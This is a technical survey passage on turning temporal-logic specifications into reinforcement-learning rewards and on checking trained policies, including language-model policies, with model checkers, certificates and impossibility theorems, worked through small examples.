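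One could also avoid assigning a penalty to the trap. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) combines a scalar reward with the acceptance condition of a Büchi automaton, because reward machines alone fail to capture some intuitive specifications. In one example, the agent learns to patrol while avoiding a hazard. Of the two routes, the safe one satisfies $\neg trap\ \mathsf{U}\ goal$ with probability 1 and the other with probability 0.9, so maximizing the probability of satisfying the formula selects the safe route without a penalty.

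### Safety rewards from a verified train model

In both MoVEMo and the two-route example, a person chooses the reward values. *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Qian and Mitsch, 2023) instead derives the safety part of the reward from a hybrid system model that a theorem prover can verify. A hybrid system combines discrete decisions, such as choosing an acceleration, with continuous motion. The paper adapts its example, a train protection system, to a simulated road vehicle that has to keep to changing speed limits.

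The model allows the controller to choose any acceleration between $-B$ and $A$ while the vehicle is within the present limit and far enough from the next one. It must brake at full force once the remaining distance is no greater than

$$\frac{v^2 - d^2}{2B} + \left(\frac{A}{B} + 1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + v\varepsilon\right)$$

where $v$ is the current speed, $d$ is the next limit and $\varepsilon$ is the time between two decisions. The first term is the distance needed to brake from $v$ to $d$. The second allows for the possibility that the vehicle accelerates for one more interval before braking. In their experiment $A$ and $B$ are 3 m/s² and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 seconds, so a vehicle going 80 km/h must start braking about 66 metres before a 40 km/h zone.

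A tool called ModelPlex turns the model into a condition that a program can evaluate at each step. The condition compares the state before the agent chooses an acceleration with the state after, and is true if the verified model allows the choice. Qian and Mitsch convert this condition into a number, much as STL robustness does for an STL formula. They prove that the choice meets the condition if the number is positive and fails it if the number is negative. A value of 0 can be inconclusive.

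The agent receives its usual reward for making progress, and whenever it violates the condition, the program adds the negative safety value. Safe choices earn nothing extra, because a bonus for a wide safety margin might teach the agent to drive too slowly. If a vehicle approaches the 40 km/h zone too fast, this reward penalizes it while there is still time to brake, unlike a handwritten penalty for speeding.

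#### What the proof leaves open

The proof covers the model and the sign of the safety value, but not the balance between safety and progress. Qian and Mitsch say that the relative size of the two parts entirely determines which takes priority. This is the same as the two-route problem, except that a verified penalty replaces the −5.

Their remedy is to rescale the safety value using functions that preserve its sign. One of these, the "strong penalty", cubes negative values. A violation of 2 then costs 8, but a violation of 0.5 costs only 0.125, so the function weakens the penalty for small violations. (A later function in the paper uses the cube root for small speed violations, which does strengthen them.)

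Another function encourages driving close to the limit by turning a positive margin $r$ into $1/r$ and leaving negative values unchanged. Suppose an agent receives the function's output directly as its reward. It earns 1 per step if it stays 1 unit below the limit, but about 50 per step on average if it spends half its time 0.01 below the limit and half 0.01 above. Although the function never changes the sign of the safety value, it rewards an agent that breaks the limit half the time more than one that stays 1 unit below it.

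Qian and Mitsch also try potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the shaping term replaces the penalty for speeding, as the description suggests, this is a drawback as well as an advantage, because the optimal policy is then the one for the progress reward alone and the verified model can affect only how the agent learns. The optimal policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if the shaping term uses the agent's discount factor, but their example sets the factor in the shaping term to 1.

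#### What the agents did

The speed limit on the test road changes every 250 metres, from 50 to 80 to 40 to 50 km/h. Qian and Mitsch trained agents with a handwritten baseline reward and with several versions of the derived reward. In one configuration, the vehicle had to meet each new limit by the start of the stretch where it applied. In the other, it had to meet the limit only by the end of the stretch, a deliberately odd requirement meant to test whether the formal model could influence behaviour.

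With the first configuration, some agents kept to the limits, but others violated them when the next limit was lower. With the second, agents trained on two of the three reward versions never violated the monitor's condition. Agents trained on the third, which rescaled the speed terms, aimed for 80 km/h at the end of the 80 km/h stretch and violated the condition as they entered the 40 km/h zone. So even a safety reward from a verified model did not reliably produce safe agents. Qian and Mitsch suggest adding a shield, which blocks unsafe actions directly.

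They report that most of the derived rewards led to faster convergence. In the first configuration, the simplest version settled after about 1,250 epochs, compared with 3,000 for the baseline. However, the baseline agent used a learning rate ten times as high as the others, so the difference may not come from the reward. Their more cautious conclusion, that partly generated rewards generally maintain the level of safety of hand-tuned ones, seems right, and is still useful if generating the rewards saves the tuning.

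### Testing rewards against a model checker

Finding out what a reward leads to requires a model of the environment. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023) describe Mungojerrie, a tool that combines such a model with a formula, a reward and a model checker. According to its documentation, the tool is "primarily designed for testing reward schemes". A reward scheme is a general rule for turning a formula into rewards, such as the constructions with an extra target state or with two discount factors. An earlier version of the paper (2021) compares writing rewards by hand to programming in assembly language, and deriving them from a formula to using a compiler.

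Mungojerrie trains an agent with the chosen reward scheme on a finite MDP and either an LTL formula or an automaton, all supplied by the user. During training, the agent receives only states and rewards, as it would in an unknown environment. Afterwards, the model checker computes the exact probability that the learned policy satisfies the formula. It can also compute the highest probability that any policy could achieve.

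In the introductory example, a gambler starts with 5 units and wants to reach 7 through fair bets. She gives up if her wealth falls to 1 unit more than once. The learned strategy bets 2 units at 5, then 3 units if she has dropped to 3, and 1 unit if she has risen to 6. Writing $p_x$ for the chance of success with $x$ units,

$$p_5 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 p_3, \qquad p_3 = \tfrac12 p_6, \qquad p_6 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 p_5$$

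which gives $p_5 = 5/7$. No strategy can do better, since fair bets keep her expected wealth at 5, and a higher chance of ending with 7 would raise it. The strategy never visits 1 unit, so the rule about giving up costs her nothing.

In a pursuit game on a 6×6 grid, one player has to keep away from another, and the moves are partly random. Hahn and colleagues consider the learned strategy impractical to check by hand, but the model checker confirmed that it was optimal from the starting position.

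They also used the tool to compare two reward schemes on a task in which two robots cross a slippery grid. One scheme gives a reward only when the run moves to the extra target state. The other gives a reward of 1 for every accepting transition. In 32,000 short training runs with various learning settings, the second scheme consistently produced policies with a success probability of 1 at some settings, and the first did not. But the estimates of success probability under the second scheme were consistently too low, while those under the first were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. A user who relied on these estimates instead of the model checker would have misjudged both schemes.

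Even the choice of automaton can affect how quickly agents learn. Hahn and colleagues trained agents with two automata for the formula $\mathsf{FG}\,x \vee \mathsf{GF}\,y$. Both accept exactly the same runs, but one makes the agent commit permanently to a guess that $x$ will hold forever, while the other lets it recover from a wrong guess. After 20,000 episodes with the standard starting estimates, agents using the first automaton had not learned the optimal policy, though they do with enough training. Hahn and colleagues therefore distinguish faithful schemes from effective ones, with which agents learn quickly. A proof can establish that a scheme is faithful, but experiments are needed to show that it is effective.

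A low success probability after training can thus come from a bad reward or from too little learning. Mungojerrie includes the 2014 Rabin-pair scheme, already known to be unfaithful, for comparison. It also accepts rewards that the user writes directly into the MDP, so it can test handmade rewards as well as derived ones. Its built-in methods include exact optimisation of discounted reward, which needs no learning and so rules out too little learning as the cause. In the two-route example, exact optimisation would choose the risky route, and model checking would show that this route satisfies $\neg trap\ \mathsf{U}\ goal$ with probability 0.9 when 1 is possible. The gap must then come from the reward and its discount factor.

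The result holds only for the model that the user supplied, and a model that overestimates a risk can let an unsafe reward pass. Suppose the designer sets the penalty at 50 and assumes a trap probability of 0.1. The safe route is then optimal, so the reward passes. If the true probability is 0.05, the same reward makes the risky route optimal, and the agent falls into the trap one time in twenty when it could have avoided it.

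## Checking the trained policy instead

A designer with a model good enough to find a reward's optimal policy can also use it to check the policy that training produced. Many researchers do this without checking the reward first, because the reward has no effect on the agent once training ends. If the policy provably satisfies the formula, any mistake in the reward has done no harm, at least in this policy. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) is a survey organised around learning policies and verifying them. It mentions reward hacking as a reason to want formal methods, but checking rewards is not one of its main topics.

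### From a policy to a Markov chain

The Markov chain that results from fixing a policy $\pi$ moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability

$$P(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,T(s,a,s')$$

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) illustrates this with an agent in state A that goes up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7. Going up leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with 0.8. Going down leads to C with probability 0.4 and to D with 0.6. The chain therefore moves from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, to C with 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, and to D with 0.42.

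Their program builds the chain outwards from the starting state. At each new state it queries the policy and adds the successors of every action to which the policy gives a probability above 0. It stops when it finds no new states. The model checker Storm then computes the probability that the property holds. Since the program only queries the network, the method works with any number of layers and neurons.

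Gross and Spieker write properties in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can express "the probability of eventually colliding is below 0.1". PCTL cannot directly express the probability of $\mathsf{F}\,goal \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg trap$, because it allows only one temporal operator inside each probability. The model checker PRISM also accepts LTL formulas. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) uses PRISM to compute the exact probability that a learned policy satisfies its LTL specification.

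The result depends on how the agent uses its network. Suppose a network has learned almost the right policy for the robot on three cells. It always moves right until the robot has reached the goal. After that, it gives "stay" a probability of 0.99 and "move right" a probability of 0.01. If the robot always takes the most likely action, it satisfies the formula with probability 0.9, the best possible. If it samples its actions, the probability $y$ of avoiding the trap forever after the first success satisfies

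$$y = 0.99y + 0.01 \times 0.9y = 0.999y$$

so $y = 0$. The same network satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 or 0, depending on a setting that has nothing to do with the reward.

### Results on three games

Gross and Spieker found the same contrast in one of their experiments. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, to train networks on three small games: Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road; Crazy Climber, where a player climbs a wall while objects fall; and Avoidance, where an agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles. They checked each policy both when it always takes its most likely action ("greedy") and when it samples its actions.

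| Property | Greedy: probability (states) | Sampled: probability (states) | States in the whole MDP | Time for sampled policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road | 0.7 (123) | 0.7 (496) | 496 | 11 s |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 (8,192) | 1.0 (40,960) | 40,960 | 1,313 s |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 (625) | 0.84 (15,625) | 15,625 | 1,325 s |

The greedy climber never collides, while the sampled one is certain to collide eventually, though not necessarily soon. Even a tiny risk at each step adds up to certainty over an unlimited run, and in training the policy climbed about 76 levels per episode. A property with a time limit, like the one for Avoidance, would be more informative.

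Building only the reachable states saved a lot of work for the greedy policies, but the sampled policies reached every state in the MDP, as expected, because a PPO network normally gives every action some positive probability. Nearly all the time went into building the models. Checking the whole Crazy Climber MDP without a policy took 0.4 seconds, compared with 22 minutes for the sampled policy.

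The Freeway result shows why an exact probability is useful. The chicken earns 1 for crossing and nothing otherwise, so its average reward estimates its chance of success. The average over 100 training episodes was 0.78, but the exact probability is 0.7. The gap is less than two standard errors, so sampling error could explain it. Gross and Spieker also found that the chicken is certain to step back to its starting position after entering the road, a behaviour the reward neither encourages nor forbids.

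The method requires a model with discrete states and actions, and a policy that depends only on the current state. A policy trained on a product MDP can meet the second condition if the state includes the automaton state.

### Language models as policies

If nobody trained the agent on the task, there may be no reward function to verify. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) apply the same procedure to language models. Their program describes each state in a prompt and parses an action from the model's answer, using a default action if the answer is unusable. They fix the random seed so that the same prompt always gives the same answer. They note that the verification does not rely on the reward definitions.

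One of their tasks is Frozen Lake, in which an agent has to cross a 4×4 grid of ice to reach a frisbee without falling into a hole. It moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Four of the five language models fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for an agent trained with RL. (All five were small open models, so these figures say little about larger ones.)

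The fifth model, Mistral, had a probability of 0. Its Markov chain has 4 states and 10 transitions, which is exactly what an agent would produce by always answering "up". Such an agent slides back and forth along the top row and never reaches the frisbee. Mistral therefore passes the safety check just as run C avoids the trap, without making progress. It would have failed a formula that also required reaching the frisbee.

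The fixed seed is a serious limitation, since many applications sample the model's answers, and the Crazy Climber result shows how much sampling can matter. Speed is another problem. A small DeepSeek reasoning model took over four hours on the 17 states of Frozen Lake and reached the five-hour time limit on a stock-trading task.

### Policies with memory

An agent that sees only part of its environment often needs memory. Recurrent neural networks provide it through a hidden state, a list of real numbers that the network updates at every step. The hidden state can take infinitely many values, so building a finite Markov chain no longer works in general.

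*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) verifies neural agents with memory against full LTL. Its environment model lists the possible next states without probabilities, and an agent passes only if every run satisfies the formula. An agent that moves right on the three cells would therefore fail whether the chance of landing in the trap were one in ten or one in a million.

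They prove that this question is decidable for formulas with a fixed time limit but undecidable in general, so their program sometimes returns "unknown". To prove $\mathsf{G}\varphi$, the program looks for an invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system can never leave. If $\varphi$ holds in every state of the set, then $\varphi$ holds forever. To disprove $\mathsf{F}\varphi$, the program looks for a run in which $\varphi$ never holds and which returns to an earlier state with the same hidden state. The system can repeat that loop forever, so $\varphi$ may never hold.

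The fast method tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each number in the network, which can make its results imprecise. In one small example, the output is always 0, but the method's upper bound is 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three, so it cannot confirm that the output is at most 2 at the third step. The bounds are too loose because the method treats two internal values as independent when both come from the same inputs. An exact method using mixed-integer linear programming gets the right answer, but takes much longer on large problems.

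Hosseini and colleagues trained three networks to balance a pole on a cart and checked whether each one always keeps the pole within a given angle and the cart near the centre. They tried four angle limits from 4.5° to 18°. A network with one layer of 16 units failed all four, and one with two layers of 16 passed all four. For a network with one layer of 32, the program proved the 4.5° limit in 41 seconds but ran out of time on the 6° and 18° limits, even though both follow from the 4.5° result.

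The printed formula limits the angle on one side only, so a policy that lets the pole fall the other way would pass. This may be a misprint, but the speed property for the racing car has the same mistake. Researchers still need to check the formula when they verify the policy instead of the reward.

Long runs also remain hard to verify. For a simulated lunar lander whose policy network had two layers of 32 units, checking the craft's angle at the tenth step took between 396 and 553 seconds. This was up to about four times as fast as an earlier method, but ten steps cover only a small part of a landing.

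### Certificates from value functions

A certificate is a function on states that proves a policy has a given property. Its conditions apply to single steps, so checking them doesn't require examining whole runs, and certificates can therefore work even with infinitely many states. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows that RL value functions can serve as certificates.

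They express the formula using pairs of sets $(A,B)$, called Streett pairs. A run satisfies a pair if visiting $A$ infinitely often implies visiting $B$ infinitely often. A certificate for the pair gives each state that the policy can reach a number $W(s) \ge 0$, subject to two rules:

- In a state that is in $A$ but not in $B$, the expected value of $W$ after the next step is lower by at least some fixed amount.
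- In a state that is in neither set, the expected value of $W$ does not rise.

In $B$, $W$ may change in any way. Since $W$ cannot fall below 0, the agent has probability 0 of visiting $A$ infinitely often without returning to $B$. The certificate thus proves that the policy satisfies the pair with probability 1. A formula with several pairs needs one certificate for each pair.

In the first of their two constructions, the reward is 1 in $B$ and in any region where the agent stays forever without visiting $A$ or $B$. Let $V(s)$ be the policy's expected return from $s$. If the policy satisfies the pair with probability 1 and the expected time to reach a rewarded state has an upper bound, then $W(s) = 1/(1-\gamma) - V(s)$ is a certificate.

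This works on the earlier four-state MDP, where $a_1$ leads to the target or a dead end with equal probability, and $a_2$ reaches the target slowly but with certainty through the waiting state. Let $A$ be the set of all states and $B$ the target, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ as before.

| State | $W$ with $a_2$ | Expected next $W$ | $W$ with $a_1$ | Expected next $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
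| Start | 7.21 | 6.90 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Waiting state | 6.90 | 6.55 | not reached | – |
| Dead end | not reached | – | 10 | 10 |

With $a_2$, $W$ falls by at least 0.31 in both states outside the target, which proves that the agent reaches the target with probability 1. $W$ is not a certificate for $a_1$, because it does not fall in the dead end. The discounted reward is higher for $a_1$, but only $a_2$ has a certificate. An unfaithful reward can still help to produce a valid proof, because the rules for $W$ don't involve the reward.

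Abate and colleagues' second construction can be used without knowing where the agent might stay forever. It rewards visits to $B$ and penalises visits to $A$ outside $B$. The minimum ratio of reward to penalty depends on how many penalised visits the policy makes on average before reaching $B$.

The experiments tested both constructions on a slippery 20×20 maze with eight formulas. For each formula, they used one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that does not. The certificates were valid for all eight satisfying policies and invalid for the others, in agreement with the model checker PRISM. For "reach $b$ and never enter a hole", PRISM gave a probability of 1 for the satisfying policy and 0.4532 for the other.

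These tests used known transition probabilities and exact value functions, and Abate and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. With a learned estimate of $V$, a failed check could result from an error in the estimate alone. The method also applies only to policies that succeed with probability 1. The best policy on the three cells succeeds with probability 0.9, so it has no certificate of this kind.

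### Tracing a failure to its cause

A failed policy check does not show whether the cause is the reward, too little exploration or a network that cannot represent a good policy. In Freeway, the trained chicken crosses with probability 0.7, while the check of the whole MDP gave 1.0, so a better policy seems to exist. The reward of 1 for crossing is faithful without discounting, but discounting could make it favour a quicker, riskier crossing. Gross and Spieker do not give the discount factor. The 898 training episodes may also have been too few, or the network, with two layers of 64 neurons, too small.

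Shao and Kwiatkowska compared their method with earlier ones on an 8×8 frozen lake. Two of the earlier schemes, the one with an extra target state and the one with two discount factors, have proofs of faithfulness. But the learners using them had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million steps, so their policies would have failed a check at that point. Shao and Kwiatkowska's fastest versions converged after about 150,000 steps.

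On another task, they kept their own method and changed one parameter at a time. The learner no longer converged to the best policy when they raised the upper limit on rewards from 0.1 to 0.5 or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9. The reward settings are the likely cause, since their theory gives a reward limit of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95 as safe values for this task. Repeating the policy check after each such change is a practical way to look for the fault, but it is not conclusive, because the discount factor also affects how fast the agent learns.

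The larger pole-balancing network's success suggests that the training reward was good enough to produce a balancing policy, so the smaller network's failure probably has another cause. It could be the network's size or an unlucky training run, since Hosseini and colleagues report only one network of each size.

Computing the reward's optimal policy on the model, as Mungojerrie can, would show whether the reward is at fault. This would probably have been quick for Gross and Spieker's games, since checking each whole MDP took two seconds or less. There is little reason to check only the policy in such cases.

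### What a pass covers

A pass applies only to the policy and model that were checked. In the earlier choice between two routes, the reward favours the risky one. An agent that has not yet discovered the risky route takes the safe one and passes the check with probability 1. With more training on the same reward, it finds the risky route and starts falling into the trap one time in ten. A team therefore has to repeat the check every time it retrains the agent.

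Checking the trained policy covers faults that no proof about the reward can detect, such as stopping training too early or sampling actions when the policy should have chosen them greedily. It can also cover the code around the network. On a taxi task, the DeepSeek model gave unusable answers in two of the six states it reached, and the program substituted a default action. The result that the taxi never runs out of fuel therefore applies to the combination of model, parser and default action, which is what a user would run.

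A team that deploys a single policy and never retrains it therefore loses little by leaving the reward unverified, provided its model is accurate.

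## Does maximising a derived reward satisfy the formula?

A designer without a model of the environment cannot check the policy in this way and has to rely on the claim that a derived reward is "correct by construction", meaning that an agent which maximises it also satisfies the formula as often as the environment allows. But one published scheme was wrong, and several theorems limit what any scheme can guarantee, so the reward or the policy may still need to be verified.

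### Accepting often and accepting for certain

An automaton accepts a run if accepting transitions recur forever, so the obvious reward is 1 for each accepting transition. Hahn and colleagues compare two policies to show that maximising this reward can favour the policy less likely to satisfy the formula. The first policy always takes an accepting transition every ten steps, so it receives an average reward of 0.1 per step and satisfies the formula with probability 1. With probability 0.5, the second policy takes an accepting transition at every step, and otherwise it never takes any. Its average reward is higher, at 0.5 per step, but it satisfies the formula with probability only 0.5.

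Scaling the reward does not change this ratio. A discount factor close to 1 does not help either, because the ratio of the discounted returns also approaches five. The reward measures how often the automaton accepts, but the formula requires only that it accept infinitely many times. The scheme with two discount factors avoids this problem by discounting mainly at accepting steps, which removes the advantage of accepting more often, and the two returns then approach 1 and 0.5.

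A penalty for failure can also fix the ranking. Suppose the second policy, when it fails, ends up in a trap with a reward of $-P$ per step. Its average reward is then $0.5 - 0.5P$, which is below 0.1 for any $P$ above 0.8. But a Büchi automaton marks only good transitions, so a scheme that takes its rewards from the automaton cannot include this penalty. Hahn and colleagues built a four-cell grid that shows the problem. One action from the start guarantees the formula, but a second, riskier action earns a higher average reward whenever its chance of a good outcome is above one half. The scheme can therefore succeed or fail depending on which automaton is used for the same formula.

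### The counterexample to the Rabin scheme

Sadigh and colleagues' 2014 scheme includes penalties, since a Rabin automaton lists bad states as well as good ones. According to their theorem, if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then maximising the reward for at least one Rabin pair produces such a policy, provided the discount factor and the penalty are high enough.

Hahn and colleagues refuted this with an agent on four cells:

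| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | start | $g_0$ |
| Bottom | $g_1$ | $b$ |

The action "rest" keeps the agent where it is. The action "go" moves it to the other cell in the same row with probability $p$, and to the other cell in the same column with probability $1-p$. The formula is

$$(\mathsf{FG}\,g_0 \vee \mathsf{FG}\,g_1) \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg b$$

so the agent must settle in one of the two good cells and never enter $b$. This is easy: go once, then rest. The first move always leads to a good cell, so the policy satisfies the formula with probability 1.

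The automaton has one Rabin pair for settling in $g_0$ and another for settling in $g_1$. In the pair for $g_0$, steps in $g_0$ are good and safe steps elsewhere are bad, because a run that keeps leaving $g_0$ never settles there. An agent that rests in $g_1$ therefore receives the penalty forever, even though it satisfies the formula. Entering $b$ brings no greater penalty than that, so an agent in $g_1$ loses no reward by leaving to try again.

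Take $p = 1/2$. From $g_1$, "go" leads back to the start half the time and to $b$ the other half. If the agent keeps going until it reaches $g_0$ or $b$, its chance $x$ of ending in $g_0$ satisfies

$$x = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12\,x, \qquad \text{so} \quad x = \tfrac23$$

If good steps receive a reward of $R_+$ and bad steps, including those after a visit to $b$, receive a penalty of $R_-$, the two policies compare as follows.

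| Policy | Probability of satisfying the formula | Average reward for the $g_0$ pair |
|---|---|---|
| Go once, then rest | 1 | $\tfrac12 R_+ - \tfrac12 R_-$ |
| Go until in $g_0$ or $b$ | 2/3 | $\tfrac23 R_+ - \tfrac13 R_-$ |

The second policy earns $(R_+ + R_-)/6$ more, whatever the values of $R_+$ and $R_-$. A larger penalty widens this gap, because most of the penalties fall on an agent that is acting correctly. The pair for $g_1$ has the same fault with the two cells swapped. For other values of $p$, the policies that the two pairs favour satisfy the formula with probabilities $1/(2-p)$ and $1/(1+p)$, which are both below 1 when $0 < p < 1$.

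The scheme fails because it fixes a pair before the first move, but the right pair depends on which state the agent reaches. Hahn and colleagues use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton because it lets the agent guess after reaching that state.

The theorem stood for four years before the counterexample appeared, and the documentation of Mungojerrie, the tool for testing reward schemes, still warns about this scheme. A proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, would have rejected the original argument because it relied on an unproved proposition. The theorems that replaced it, including the ones on average rewards below, also have conventional written proofs. Checking them by machine would require formalising MDPs, automata and end components, which is a lot of work. Searching for counterexamples takes much less work. The counterexample to this theorem needs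 only four cells and two actions, so a program that generated small MDPs and compared the best policy for the reward with the best policy for the formula might well have found one like it.

### Choosing the reward before seeing the environment

Alur and colleagues used their strict version of faithfulness to study whether any translation scheme could avoid such failures. The translation program must produce the reward without access to the transition probabilities, and that reward must work in every environment with the same states and actions.

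Prior work has proved that no discounted reward can guarantee that maximising it satisfies the formula, even for the formula "eventually reach the target". The proof uses an MDP in which action $a_1$ may lead straight to the target and action $a_2$ leads to a waiting state.

1. Suppose first that $a_1$ always reaches the target and that the agent can never leave the waiting state. Only $a_1$ is right, so staying in the target forever must earn more than waiting forever, by some margin.
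2. Because of discounting, there is some step $t$ after which nothing can change the return by more than half this margin.
3. Now let the agent leave the waiting state for the target with a tiny probability at each step, so small that it is almost certainly still waiting at step $t$. The return of $a_2$ hardly changes, but $a_2$ now reaches the target with probability 1.
4. Lower the success probability of $a_1$ slightly below 1. Its return is still higher, but $a_1$ is now the wrong choice.

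For example, with a reward of 1 per step in the target, a discount factor of 0.9, and a probability of 0.001 of leaving the waiting state at each step, the return of $a_2$ is about 0.08. The return of $a_1$ is nine times its success probability. If $a_1$ succeeds with probability 0.01, its return is 0.09, which is higher than that of $a_2$, even though $a_2$ always succeeds. If $a_1$ succeeds with probability 0.99, the designer needs a discount factor of about 0.99999 to rank $a_2$ higher. If the probability of leaving the waiting state is then halved, that discount factor is too low.

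The proof does not restrict how much of the agent's history the reward can depend on, so even a reward that used the whole history would fail. A small modification extends the result to safety formulas such as $\mathsf{G}\,\neg trap$.

None of this contradicts the faithfulness theorems for the schemes with an extra target state or two discount factors, because the thresholds in those theorems vary by environment. Alur and colleagues describe the usual practice, picking a large default value, as a heuristic.

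### Errors too small to notice

Estimating the transition probabilities accurately may not be enough to set the parameter, because a tiny change in the probabilities can completely change the optimal policy for a formula. Alur and colleagues call a specification robust if an optimal policy for a sufficiently accurate model is always close to optimal in the true environment. Discounted rewards meet this definition, but Littman and others had shown in 2017 that safety formulas do not.

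Suppose a robot must stay safe forever and can either stand still or jump. In the true environment, standing still is always safe and jumping is always fatal. An estimated model gets both probabilities wrong by 0.001. In this model, standing still is safe with probability 0.999 at each step, and a jump is fatal with probability 0.999 and otherwise leads to permanent safety. A robot that stands still forever in the estimated model eventually comes to harm with probability 1, while one that jumps survives with probability 0.001. The best policy for the estimated model is therefore to jump, which is always fatal in the true environment.

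A discounted reward of 1 per safe step would avoid this mistake. At a discount factor of 0.9, standing still has a return of 10 in the true environment and 9.91 in the estimated one, so it remains the best choice in both. This robustness makes discounted rewards easy to learn from, but also prevents them from matching a safety formula exactly.

Alur and colleagues turn this into a second impossibility theorem, which also covers schemes that modify the environment. In a sampling-based reduction, a program may add states or random events, as long as it can simulate the new environment using samples from the old one. Adding the extra target state is an example, because a program can draw the random number that decides whether the agent goes there. A reduction is robust if policies close to optimal for the reward are also close to optimal for the formula. Robustness matters because training rarely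 reaches the exact optimum.

No such reduction from safety formulas to discounted rewards is robust. The reduction doesn't use the environment's probabilities, so it would have to produce the same construction for the robot's true environment and for the estimated one. Since these environments are almost identical, their modified versions would be too. An optimal policy for the modified estimated environment would then be nearly optimal for the modified true one, because discounted rewards are robust. The reduction would turn that policy into one that does well on the formula in both original environments. But no policy does, since one environment requires standing still and the other jumping.

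The theorem applies if each step of the new environment uses at most one step of the old one, and the argument extends to any fixed number of steps. Whether allowing an unlimited number would help is an open problem. Alur and colleagues note that even if it did, the result might be of little use, because a single simulated step could take arbitrarily long.

### How much data would be enough?

The impossibility theorems so far concern rewards, so a learner might do better by working on the formula directly. The usual standard for learning is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The user chooses an error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, and the learner must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, produce a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, the formula and the size of the MDP, but not on the unknown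 transition probabilities.

Alur and colleagues proved that no learner meets this standard for all safety formulas. At about the same time, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) showed in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a learner can meet it for an LTL formula exactly when the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of initial steps always settles whether a run satisfies it. For example, "$a$ holds now and at the next step" is finitary, but $\mathsf{F}\,goal$, $\mathsf{G}\,\neg trap$ and their combination are not.

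The proof starts with two environments that are hard to tell apart. In both, the agent begins in a state $g$ and wants to reach a state $h$. In the first, action $a_1$ leads to $h$ with probability $p$ and action $a_2$ leads to a dead end with probability $p$. Otherwise the agent stays in $g$. The second environment swaps the two actions. In each environment, the best policy always repeats the action that can lead to $h$, and it reaches $h$ with probability 1.

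Until the agent has left $g$ at least once, it can only guess which action is right. The probability of seeing no exit in $N$ samples is at least $(1-p)^N$, and a guess is wrong at least half the time in one of the two environments. To keep the failure probability at $\delta$ or below, the learner therefore needs

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 16 samples for $p = 0.1$, about 1,600 for $p = 0.001$ and about 1.6 million for $p = 0.000001$. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough. Better exploration would not help, because the bound holds even for a learner that can sample any action in any state at any time.

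To cover other formulas, Yang and colleagues prove that every non-finitary formula has an infinite run where, after any finite number of steps, a different continuation could change whether the formula is satisfied. For $\mathsf{F}\,goal \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg trap$, one such run visits the goal and then only unlabelled states. It satisfies the formula, but visiting the trap after any number of those states would violate it. With such a run, they can label their two environments so that satisfying the formula amounts to reaching $h$, and the same lower bound applies.

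They also tested existing algorithms, including those of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues. One test used the two-action environment, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001 and between 10 and 100,000 samples. For Bozkurt and colleagues' Q-learning method, the chance of a nearly optimal policy rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, at every value of $p$, but this took far more samples when $p$ was small. The other algorithms behaved similarly. The algorithms work with enough samples, but a user who doesn't know $p$ cannot tell whether training has gone on long enough.

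Fu and Topcu's method has a PAC guarantee only because the user supplies a suitable time horizon, which itself depends on the unknown probabilities.

### Asking for less

A designer can get a guarantee by choosing a finitary formula, such as "reach the target within 100 steps". Yang and colleagues prove that every finitary formula is learnable, by reducing it to an ordinary reward problem over a fixed number of steps. Such formulas are long in plain LTL ("$a$ holds for 100 steps" takes 100 terms), so researchers have designed more compact languages for them.

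The deadline then becomes part of the specification. In the four-state MDP, $a_1$ reaches the target half the time and $a_2$ waits, with a probability of 0.05 of moving on at each step. With a deadline of 10 steps, $a_2$ succeeds with probability 0.37, so $a_1$ is better. With a deadline of 100 steps, $a_2$ succeeds with probability 0.99. A designer who doesn't care when the agent arrives still has to choose a deadline, and the choice can decide which policy is best.

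Discounted LTL replaces the fixed deadline with gradual decay. In one version, "eventually reach the target" has the value $0.9^k$, rather than just true, if the agent reaches the target after $k$ steps. In 2017, Littman and others argued for discounting the temporal operators. In 2023, Alur, Bastani and others showed how to turn a discounted formula into a discounted reward machine when all its operators share one discount factor. The reward can then match the formula exactly, since both discount the future in the same way.

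In the four-state MDP, the discounted formula has an expected value of 0.45 under $a_1$ and about 0.28 under $a_2$, so the formula itself now ranks the coin flip higher. This ranking is right if the designer values speed that much. Otherwise the mismatch remains, but it is now between the formula and the designer's intention, and it cannot be detected with a theorem about rewards.

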